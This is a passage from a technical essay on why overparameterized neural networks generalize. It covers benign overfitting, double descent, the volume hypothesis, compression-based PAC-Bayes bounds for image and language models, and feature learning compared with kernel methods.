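R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

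If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Fitting the label noise, whose variance is σ², then adds an error of about

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all approach zero as n grows. In words, the strong directions must be few compared with the examples, the weak directions must be far more numerous than the examples, and the total variance must be small compared with n, so that the weak directions do not drown the signal.

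Suppose there are 100 training examples, one strong direction of variance 1 that determines the label, and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001 each. The estimated weight on the strong direction is about 1% too small. The weak directions fit the rest of every training label, including its noise. On a new input, the weak features are almost perpendicular to those of every training example, so this fit adds an error of only about n/R₁ = 1% of the noise variance. Estimating the strong weight adds another 1%. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier generalized for the same reason, even though it stored the noise of its training points.

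Bartlett and colleagues also found that benign overfitting is rare when the number of directions is infinite and the covariance is fixed. For variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), it occurs only if α = 1 and β > 1. If the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n, adding a small, equal amount of variance in every direction is enough, provided that the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

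This theorem does not extend to deep networks as it stands. A very wide network with a suitable starting point behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters, but its features violate the theorem's assumption that each input is a transformed set of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues called the extension to deep networks "an important open problem", and others have since analysed two-layer networks. Questions remain even for linear regression, because the result above depends on measuring the size of the weights by their sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other measures, including the sum of absolute values that statisticians commonly use, whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian.

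### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to a curve that seemed to extend the textbook one. After the textbook rise, test error peaks near the point where the model can just fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found this double descent in two-layer networks, and also in linear regression on random features, decision trees and boosting, a method that adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

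A standard calculation for linear regression produces the peak without a neural network. The model is fitted to 100 examples, each with d independent Gaussian features of variance 1. Each label is a linear function of those features plus noise of variance σ². The fit uses ordinary least squares when d is below 100 and the minimum-norm solution when d is above 100. The noise adds an expected error of σ²d/(99 − d) for d up to 98, and 100σ²/(d − 101) for d from 102 upwards.

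| Features d | Error due to label noise | Average share of each true weight recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 100% |
| 90 | 10σ² | 100% |
| 98 | 98σ² | 100% |
| 102 | 100σ² | 98% |
| 110 | 11σ² | 91% |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 10% |

When d is close to 100, there is almost no choice among exact fits, and matching the noise may take very large weights. With more features, small changes to many weights can match the noise, and the minimum-norm solution uses these small changes. If all the features matter equally, though, this solution also spreads the signal too thinly, so a large model predicts poorly despite its low error from noise, as the last column shows. In the benign case, the signal lies in a few strong directions, which avoids this problem.

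Wilson explains the second descent through effective dimension, following Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. For a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and a positive constant α,

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

An eigenvalue of the Hessian much larger than α adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds nearly 0. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space, so N_eff is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine. Wilson shows that N_eff rises and then falls as a residual network for image classification grows wider, and that the test loss falls with it in the second descent. In this account, once many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, flat solutions, around which the loss hardly changes, take up a growing share of the space and become easier to find.

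Wilson applies the same account to linear regression, where it has a gap. With squared error, the Hessian is XᵀX. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, point out that without regularization α goes to zero, and N_eff then equals n for every d above n. A constant N_eff cannot explain why error falls as d grows. Fixing α at a positive value does not by itself make N_eff fall, since adding a feature can never lower the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX. Something else must also change with d, such as the scale of the features or the value of α. The minimum-norm calculation in the table needs no such adjustment.

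Each feature in Wilson's linear demonstration is the label plus independent noise. Adding features therefore adds information as well as parameters, and error would fall for the same reason that averaging more noisy measurements gives a better estimate.

Researchers described double descent before modern networks existed, which suggests that it is not a discovery about them. Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989 and 1990, followed by a 1991 paper that LeCun co-wrote. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) also cites a 1989 article by Vallet and colleagues on the minimum-norm solution and a 2000 paper by Robert Duin on classifiers in "almost empty spaces". Earlier researchers called the effect "peaking".

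Curth and colleagues dispute the curve's horizontal axis. In Belkin's tree experiment, the number of parameters first grows because a single tree gets more leaves. Once the tree has as many leaves as the data allow, the only way to add parameters is to average over more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the two quantities separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees lowered the error. The second descent began exactly where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it. Boosting behaved the same way.

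In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution equals ordinary least squares on n new features, built from all d original features in a preliminary step that doesn't use the labels. Once d exceeds n, adding features improves this basis, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. By varying the number of extra features and the number of fitted coefficients separately, they produced several peaks in test error, some of them in models that did not fit the training data exactly.

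They then replaced the parameter count with a measure based on the weights each method gives the training labels, since all three methods predict with weighted sums of those labels. If s(x) is the list of weights for an input x, the measure is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖² over the inputs of interest. It equals n/k for a method that averages the k nearest neighbours. For the linear model, the measure on training inputs stays at n once the model fits the training data exactly, but on new inputs it falls as d grows. Plotting error against the measure on new inputs turns the double descent curve back into a U. This result partly follows from how the measure is defined, because for linear regression ‖s(x)‖²σ² is the variance of the prediction at x. The new plot shows that the variance falls in the second descent, which happens because of the minimum-norm rule.

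The same work suggests why statisticians did not see the curve earlier. In much of the older literature, they evaluated models on new labels at the same inputs used in training. All exact fits make identical predictions at those inputs, so no second descent can appear. Curth and colleagues did not include deep networks in their study.

### From linear models to networks

Wilson's case against rethinking generalization can be set out as three premises:

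1. Benign overfitting, double descent and the success of models with more parameters than examples all occur in ordinary linear models and Gaussian processes.
2. In those models, a soft preference for simple solutions explains these behaviours, and long-standing theory accounts for it.
3. Neural networks have a preference of the same kind.

If all three hold, the behaviours have the same explanation in networks, and they give no reason to rethink generalization.

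The experiments with simple models establish the first premise, at least in the broader sense of benign overfitting. On its own, this shows only that the behaviours are not peculiar to networks. Someone who found them baffling in a network could reply that linear regression is baffling too. The reply has some merit, because people had misunderstood the simple models as well. Textbooks warned against exact fits in general, Bishop's comparison misjudged large polynomials, and the condition for harmless overfitting in linear regression dates from 2019.

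The derivation answers the reply. The table's peak and second descent follow from the variance of a linear estimate, and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues uses eigenvalues, which are familiar to every statistician. The result was new, but it required no new concepts. The Contradiction and New-concepts readings of "mysterious" therefore both fail for linear regression. The second premise is sound if "long-standing theory" means the concepts, but it overstates what was known if it means that anyone had worked out the answer decades ago.

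Applying the explanation to networks is harder, because similar curves can have different causes. Curth and colleagues show that the second descent comes from averaging over trees in forests, and from a better basis for a minimum-norm fit in regression. Both lower the variance, but understanding one would not explain how the other works. Finding the same curve in a network is therefore a reason to look for a similar cause, but the third premise needs evidence about networks themselves.

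Wilson offers evidence that neural networks also prefer simple solutions. Larger trained networks have lower effective dimension, and larger language models tend to generate simpler sequences. But Wilson grants that this preference differs from the polynomial's, which the modeler writes into the loss. Nobody wrote such a preference into the network's loss, and researchers disagree about where it comes from.

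### Whether gradient descent supplies the preference

The common view is that the preference for simple solutions comes from the training method. On this view, many settings of the weights fit the data, most of them would generalize badly, and gradient descent happens to reach the good ones. Wilson thinks this is close to backwards. According to the alternative, which researchers call the volume hypothesis, settings that fit the data and generalize well take up far more of the weight space than settings that fit and generalize badly, so almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one.

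One way to test the hypothesis is to choose all the weights at random, check whether the network fits the training data, and repeat until it does. This "guess and check" method uses no gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried it along with other gradient-free methods and concluded that good generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer. Huang, Emam and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had already trained one image network with eleven gradient-based methods and two others, and every version generalized far better than a linear model. Wilson also cites Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who trained large networks on the full data set at every step instead of on random batches and did nearly as well. Their result shows that the randomness of the batches is not needed, but full-batch training is still gradient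 descent, and Geiping's version also relied on explicit regularization.

The cubic shows how both sides could be right in different cases. If we guess and check, drawing its coefficients from a bell curve of variance 1 and keeping only the draws that fit the three original points, the predictions at x = 2 centre on 5 but typically miss it by about 4.2. Gradient descent from zero always gives 5. If the coefficient of xʲ instead has variance 10⁻ʲ, guess and check gives 2.06, plus or minus 0.19. The search method can matter a great deal unless the starting distribution strongly favours good functions, in which case it hardly matters. The two sides disagree about which case real networks resemble.

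Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found a flaw in the original. They trained 2,000 small networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using only 16 training images. When they drew the starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. But with starting weights this large, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, so gradient descent practically stops there. With the starting weights practitioners normally use, gradient descent's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change this network's classifications.

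These figures partly support both sides. Guessing labels at random would give about 50% accuracy, so the architecture alone adds more than 30 points. An account that credits only gradient descent cannot explain this gain. But guess and check makes over four times as many errors as properly initialized gradient descent. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, yet further training improved almost all of them.

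Wider networks did better under gradient descent but hardly any better under guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. This does not fit well with Wilson's suggestion that extra parameters help by enlarging the share of good solutions. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check and were no better, and often worse, under gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. The experiments used only two-class problems with at most a few dozen training images, because the computation needed for guessing grows exponentially with the number of images. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

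*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs instead of experiments to study a simplified network, a product of matrices. The network must reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all of it. The paper proves that as the matrices become wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to generalize well in such cases, so the optimizer is necessary here. Intuitively, a product of very wide random matrices behaves like a table of independent numbers, and fitting some of them reveals nothing about the rest.

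Depth has the opposite effect in their model. With linear layers and suitable scaling, adding layers improves guess and check until it generalizes perfectly, because a product of many random matrices is close to low rank. This disagrees with Peleg and Hein's observation about depth, which Alexander and colleagues think confounding factors may have affected. They consider the volume hypothesis an open question for real networks that are both wide and deep.

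Wilson's statement that the optimizer's biases are not needed for "respectable generalization" holds in some of these tests and fails in others. His claim about generalization theory depends less on these results, because a guarantee based on the trained network's simplicity applies regardless of the method that found the network. But explaining a preference for simple solutions that comes partly from gradient descent requires studying gradient descent, as Simon and colleagues propose to do.

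## Compression bounds and whether a guarantee explains

A guarantee based on simplicity needs a way to measure the simplicity of a network with millions of weights. Wilson uses the size of the file that stores the network. If a network fits its training data and compresses to a small enough file, a short proof gives an upper limit on its error on new data. Researchers have computed such limits for image classifiers and language models, though usually for an altered version of the network they wanted to understand.

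### The bound and its proof

Let h be a function, such as a network with particular weights. R(h) is its expected error on new data and R̂(h) its error on n independent training examples. The hypothesis space may be infinite, provided that someone could list its members one by one, which is what "countable" means. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every function a weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the space then satisfies

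R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate. The term ln(1/P(h)) is small for functions with high prior probability and large for the rest. The term ln(1/δ) grows with the confidence required and is about 3 at the 95% level. If the prior is uniform over N functions, ln(1/P(h)) is ln N, and the formula becomes the older bound for a finite hypothesis space. With an unequal prior, some functions in a huge space can have tight guarantees.

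The proof starts with one function h fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the function's true error exceeds its training error by t or more to exp(−2nt²/Δ²). Setting this expression equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each function its own margin, which is the square-root term in the bound. The chance that the gap between true and training error exceeds the margin for at least one function is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, which is at most δ. The bound therefore holds for whichever function training picks, with probability at least 1 − δ.

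In effect, the prior divides a fixed allowed probability of failure among the functions. It doesn't have to be a true belief about the world, and training doesn't have to use it. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds as long as the prior doesn't depend on the training data. Some people object that weights are continuous and so can't form a countable set. Wilson replies that computers store every weight with finite precision.

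### File size as a prior

If a decompression program is fixed before training and no valid file is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−file length) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior. A network h with a file of C bits then has P(h) = 2^(−C), which gives ln(1/P(h)) = C ln 2. Ordinary files don't mark their own end, and adding 2 ln C makes up for that.

The ideal file would be the shortest program that outputs the network. Its length is the network's Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute this length in general, but any file that reproduces the network sets an upper limit on it and therefore gives a valid bound. The architecture's description doesn't count towards the length because it doesn't depend on the data.

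For 50,000 training images in ten classes, 95% confidence and no training errors, the bound works out as follows.

| What the file stores | Size in bits | Bound on error | Sharper bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-compressed network | 8,000 | 24% | 10.5% |
| Network that has memorised random labels | 166,000 | 107% | 90% |
| Ten million uncompressed 32-bit weights | 320,000,000 | 4,710% | 100% |

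The last column uses the fact that a function with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to P(h)δ gives ε = 1 − (P(h)δ)^(1/n), a tighter bound than the square-root one when there are no training errors.

Ten million raw weights give a vacuous bound even if the network is excellent, because nobody has yet shown that it has a short description. With random labels, no short description exists. The memorising network and the images together reproduce the 50,000 labels, so the network's file also describes those labels. A random list of that length takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives the counting argument. There are far fewer short files than possible lists, so fewer than one random list in 500 has a description even ten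 bits shorter than that. The sharper bound for the memorising network is 90%, exactly the error rate of guessing. File size therefore passes the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed, because it separates real labels from random ones.

### What PAC-Bayes adds

The countable bound specifies one network exactly, which is often more detail than the network's performance requires. Suppose all values of a weight between 0 and 1 are equally likely under the prior, and any value within a certain interval of width 1/16 works equally well. Specifying an exact 32-bit value takes 32 bits, but specifying the interval takes only 4.

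PAC-Bayes bounds make use of this saving. They replace the single function with a probability distribution Q over functions, and replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. In the example, KL is ln 16, or 4 bits. David McAllester's version from 1999 holds for every Q at once, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

average R(h) over Q ≤ average R̂(h) over Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

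A flat solution, whose weights can change a little without raising the loss, allows a wide Q and so a small KL. The guarantee applies to a network drawn at random from Q. Wilson points out that PAC-Bayes can also apply to an ordinary network with fixed weights, although people often conclude that it can't, because Q may put all its probability on one function. KL is then ln(1/P(h)), and the result is almost the same as the countable bound.

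### Image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first useful bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started, so KL measured only what training had changed.

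For six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the error bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. These bounds apply to randomised versions of the networks, which draw all their weights afresh for each prediction and misclassified at most about 3.5% of test images. The original networks, which the bounds don't cover, misclassified under 2%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained one of the networks on random labels, the KL divergence rose from 5,144 to 201,131 and the bound rose to 135%.

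*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard procedure for shrinking networks to bound the error on a much harder problem. Its bound of 96.5% is only slightly below the error from guessing among 1,000 classes, and the paper calls its bounds "far from tight".

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) achieved much stronger compression by restricting training from the start. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the file holds little besides w. They also rounded the numbers in w to a few allowed values during training. When they tried several settings and kept the best, they added enough bits to record the choice.

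| Data set | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed before any training | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network normally on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound from the remaining images. This is legitimate because the prior doesn't depend on those images. But the final network hardly differed from the one at the centre of the prior, so the bound amounted to the error on held-out images plus a margin for chance. They say that such a bound gives "no explanation for generalization at all". Wilson, a co-author, later cited the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 to show how tight these bounds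 can be, without mentioning that the prior had used training data.

The CIFAR-10 error bound that covers the whole of learning is 58.2%. It applies to a small image network with 3,500 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of seven levels, in a 1.2-kilobyte file. In the simple formula, a file of that size adds about 26 percentage points to the training error, so training error must make up more than half of the 58.2%. The compressed network fits its training images much worse than an ordinary one does.

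Even so, the bounds change in sensible ways when the data change. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which slides filters across an image, with a plain one, each with 500,000 weights. The convolutional network compressed better on ordinary photographs but lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels. With shuffled labels, neither network got an error bound below 100% at any level of compression. Training on random batches or the full data set at each step made almost no difference, with bounds of 74.7% and 75.3% respectively for a larger CIFAR-10 network.

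### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so the bound's Δ would be infinite. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) smoothed the model's predictions by mixing in a small share α of uniform guessing, so that every token in a vocabulary of size V gets a probability of at least α/V.

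Tokens in the same text also depend on one another, so the researchers counted each document as one example. With so few examples, they needed extreme compression. They pretrained models inside a small subspace, much as in the image work, and got the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. The largest model had more than 800 million weights. The bounds cover only these restricted, smoothed models, which wrote ungrammatical text, according to the follow-up paper.

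The follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), used an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on those before it. This allowed every token to count as an example, and the data set had 1.2 trillion tokens. With so much data, rounding each weight to between two and four bits compressed the models enough to give non-vacuous bounds, even for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. Models rounded in this way still write good text.

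The gain came with a narrower guarantee. It limits the average loss on next tokens drawn afresh for passages already in the training data, but doesn't cover new passages. The 2024 paper argues that this loss is still informative, because many passages could be followed by any of several tokens. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this loss had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

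Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked how the guarantee changes as models grow. They took models from the open Pythia family at the point in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient use of a computing budget. Their bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding

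Here C is the file size per training token, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2C) is the amount that smoothing adds to the bound. In a typical case from the paper, with three bits per weight, the added terms come to about 1.8 nats on top of a training loss of about 2. The model typically gives the right token a 1 in 7 chance, while the bound guarantees about 1 in 45. Guessing would give 1 in 50,000.

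In the experiments, with four bits per weight, the bound improved as models grew from 70 million weights upwards. Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it didn't round properly. The bound improved because training loss fell, the loss varied less and rounding did less damage. The largest term, C ln V, didn't shrink, because C stays the same when the bits per weight and tokens per weight are fixed. As in the 2024 paper, the guarantee covers the rounded and smoothed model on redrawn next tokens in training passages.

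### Whether larger networks compress better

Wilson makes the stronger claim that larger models can take up less total memory after training than smaller ones. In their 2022 work on images, Lotfi and colleagues found the reverse, with tighter bounds for networks with fewer weights. They suspected that their compression method was the cause, and in their 2023 work on language models they found that larger models did compress better.

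Finzi and colleagues added an estimate based on the training curve. If a model's loss on each new batch soon approaches its final loss, the model can't have absorbed much from the later batches. By this estimate, the information in the Pythia models grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. But the estimate is a heuristic and doesn't produce a file that anyone could use to rebuild the model.

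*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does. It uses a teacher network, which learns from real data, and a student network, which is the one to be compressed. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches from a shared random seed. A selection rule picks one batch in such a way that it amounts to a random sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the compressed file records its number. Anyone who has the untrained student, the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the trained student exactly by repeating the training. Recording each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero when the two networks already agree. The length of the file therefore doesn't depend directly on how many weights the student has.

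With this method, the file needed to reach a given loss shrank as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shrank the file. The resulting bounds for language models were tighter than those from four-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no damage, and they tightened further with scale.

This is the best evidence so far for Wilson's claim, but it compares models at equal loss. A larger model reaches a given loss after fewer batches, so its file lists fewer choices. When Qiu and colleagues trained larger models on proportionately more data, the total file still grew, though more slowly than the number of weights. They also note that larger models use more computing power to compress and decompress, and think that smaller ones might shrink further with the same computing power. The bound covers the student, which learned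 from the teacher's samples, not the teacher, which was trained in the usual way. Qiu and colleagues calculated the file lengths without writing the files, because finding the right candidates could take exponentially long.

### Certifying and explaining

A test set certifies a network's performance better than any of these bounds. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, 10,000 test images were enough to show that a network's true error was at most about half a percentage point above the measured 1.8%. The compression bound on the error of the network's randomised version was 16.1%. Compression bounds are therefore worth having only if they help to explain the performance.

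Compression bounds do explain part of why a network generalizes. At most 2^8,000 networks can be stored in 8,000 bits. The chance that a given one matches 50,000 random ten-class labels is 10^(−50,000), or about 2^(−166,000), so the chance that any of them does is below 2^(−158,000). A network that small can't have fitted its training data by luck, and must have found a pattern. A test score shows that a network does well, but not why. A bound whose prior was learned from most of the data explains little more than a test score does.

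This explanation uses only concepts from long before deep learning. Compressed size also provides the precise measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues found missing in 2016. The explanation removes most of the support for the Contradiction reading of "mysterious", at least for networks that someone has managed to compress. It explains only a modest amount, though. An error bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 explains why a network does better than guessing, but the small Inception network in the 2016 experiments got only about 14% of new images wrong.

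Critics object that these bounds can be computed only after the network has been trained. That limits their use for prediction, but an explanation can come after the event. An engineer can examine a bridge that survived an earthquake and find out why it stood. Wilson considers it a strength that a bound can be computed from a single trained network, because the bound shows how much of the behaviour the theory accounts for.

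A more serious problem is that the bound takes compressibility as given. The proof doesn't explain why gradient descent, in a space full of networks that fit the data, arrives at one with a short description. Wilson leaves that question open, and Finzi and colleagues write that their own argument from the training curve "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". So the Not-yet-explained reading still stands for this part of the problem. A complete account would also have to explain why photographs and text have short descriptions at all, which is partly a fact about the world.

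A further difficulty is that the bounds apply to altered networks. Wilson replies that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, that being able to compress a network is itself informative, and that the newer language-model bounds don't require restricting the weights to a subspace. The last reply holds for LLaMA2-70B, which stays useful after rounding. But the CIFAR-10 network behind the 58.2% figure has a large training error, so the first reply doesn't apply to it.

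The linear classifier that Nagarajan and Kolter constructed shows how much can depend on the alteration. It generalizes almost perfectly although its weights store the random noise of all its training points. A file that reproduced the classifier exactly would have to record that noise, and with only 100 examples the bound would be vacuous. A version without the noise might have a short file and a good bound, but we would still need to explain why the noisy original does just as well. Compressibility is sufficient for generalization but not necessary, and Lotfi and colleagues did not claim in 2022 that networks which generalize must be compressible.

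In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter give a negative result for PAC-Bayes bounds, in particular those that theorists convert from a guarantee for a randomly drawn network into one for a single fixed network. This doesn't invalidate the published numbers, but nobody can assume that a bound for a compressed or randomised network also holds for the original. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also counts Dziugaite and Roy's bound among those that can fail to improve with more training data, even though the network does.

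### Small changes to training

An explanation of a network's test error should also change little when the error changes little. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (October 2025) tested this by making small changes to training that barely affected test error. One of their measures was the path norm, which adds up the products of the weights along every route through the network. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the path norm was about 100,000 with one common optimizer. It fell to about 0.1 with another optimizer at the same step size, then rose above 100,000 again when they cut the new optimizer's step size to a tenth. It also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data.

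A standard PAC-Bayes measure computed from the weights was steadier, but its values were nearly identical for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the network's error differed widely across the three.

Zhang and Louis then argued that the compressed network's training error in the 2022 compression bounds is large and grows with the size of the training set, so it contributes most of the bound. They also argued that the KL complexity term hardly changes with the number of examples. They concluded that the bound may measure the quality of the compression more than it explains the original network.

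The point about training error is convincing and agrees with the arithmetic for the 58.2%. The flat KL seems less damaging. If the experimenter fixes the length of w and the number of rounding levels, the file will be about the same size whatever the data, so part of the flatness probably comes from the method. Lotfi and colleagues instead searched for the best length of w on each data set, which ranged from 1,000 for digits to 10,000 for CIFAR-100. Even a constant KL means a smaller penalty as data accumulate, because the bound divides KL by the number of examples.

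Zhang and Louis prefer a different PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on the marginal likelihood. For classification without training errors, the marginal likelihood is the probability p that a network with random weights drawn from the prior P fits all the training labels. If Q is P restricted to the networks that fit, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p), so a p of 2^(−8,000) has the same effect on the bound as an 8,000-bit file. The probability p is also the success rate of guess and check, so the bound covers a typical network found by that method.

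Since p doesn't depend on how the network is trained, changing the optimizer or step size can't affect the bound. In tests by Zhang and Louis, the bound ranked the three data sets correctly, tracked the fall in error as training data increased, and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. This supports Wilson's general approach more than it undermines it, because the bound belongs to the PAC-Bayes family and Wilson also treats marginal likelihood as a measure of how well a model will generalize.

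Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound's stability comes with a limitation, since the bound can't reflect any benefit from the optimizer, a benefit that was large in Peleg and Hein's small experiments. Nobody can compute p directly for a large network, so Zhang and Louis approximate it with a Gaussian process. That model's measure of similarity between inputs is fixed in advance, so the bound leaves out whatever a network gains by learning its own features from the data.

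## Learned features and general-purpose learning

Wilson singles out feature learning, the low-loss paths that join separately trained networks, and the ability of one design to learn from many kinds of data. Feature learning makes a stronger case than double descent that deep learning needs new concepts, because ordinary linear regression can't learn features.

### Fixed and learned features

Many statistical models compute a prediction in the form

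f(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The functions φ are the features, or basis, and training sets only the weights w. For a polynomial, the features are the powers 1, x, x² and so on. A neural network has the form

f(x) = w·φ(x, v)

where w holds the last layer's weights and v holds all the earlier ones. Training adjusts v as well, so it changes the features themselves.

The features determine which inputs a model treats as alike. In a kernel method, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their feature vectors, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. With the RBF kernel, similarity depends only on the distance between the inputs, which for photographs is calculated from their pixel-by-pixel differences. Fixed features limit how much such a model can learn from a given number of examples, but not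 what it can represent.

Suppose the task is to estimate how far a face in a photograph is tilted. Two people tilted at 30 degrees may differ in skin, hair and lighting, so their photographs may differ more in their pixels than photographs of one person at 30 and 45 degrees. A pixel-based kernel then treats the two photographs of one person as more similar, even though the tilts differ. Wilson grants that enough data can make up for this, since a model trained on many faces at 59 and 61 degrees can interpolate to 60. But a network whose features depend on tilt rather than identity can predict 60 degrees after training only on distant angles.

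Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, tried this task with photographs of forty people. They rotated the images at random by up to 90 degrees either way, trained on thirty people and tested on the other ten. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel had a typical error of 16.33 degrees, against 6.07 for one whose kernel used a network's features. That comparison is unfair, because the fixed kernel had 1,000 labelled images and the learned one had 12,000. But an older model that also had only 1,000 labels, and took its features from a network trained on the remaining images without their labels, had an error of 6.42, so most of the improvement didn't need the extra labels.

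Theorists can prove a gap of this kind in simpler settings. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers with equal variance, and the answer is a cubic function of one weighted sum of them. A learner that looks for the weighted sum has about 1,000 unknowns to estimate. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike has to allow for all of the about 167 million cubic terms in 1,000 variables, and it needs a number of examples on that scale.

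*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) shows that kernels suffer from this "curse of dimensionality" when the inputs vary about equally in all directions, while networks can overcome it by learning which directions matter. The gap narrows if the inputs vary mainly in the directions that matter, because the distance between inputs then already reflects the relevant differences. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that photographs vary this way, which would explain why kernels come close to networks on some image tasks. When they altered the training images to test this, the kernels lost much more accuracy than the networks.

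### Kernels that learn

Wilson replies that people who compare networks with kernels nearly always assume a fixed kernel. Deep kernel learning, the method in the face experiment, passes each input through a network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the results, giving k(g(x), g(x′)). Training adjusts the network and the kernel together. Kernels and networks can therefore be combined, but the features still come from a network.

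Other kernels learn without one. The 2015 paper also covers sixteen tables of numerical data. The best of several learned kernels without a network had a lower error than a plain network on six of the tables, a higher error on six, and the same error on four. (Picking the best kernel afterwards flatters the kernels somewhat.)

A kernel method can also find the directions that matter. After fitting a function f, one computes its gradient ∇f at every training input and averages the products:

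M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

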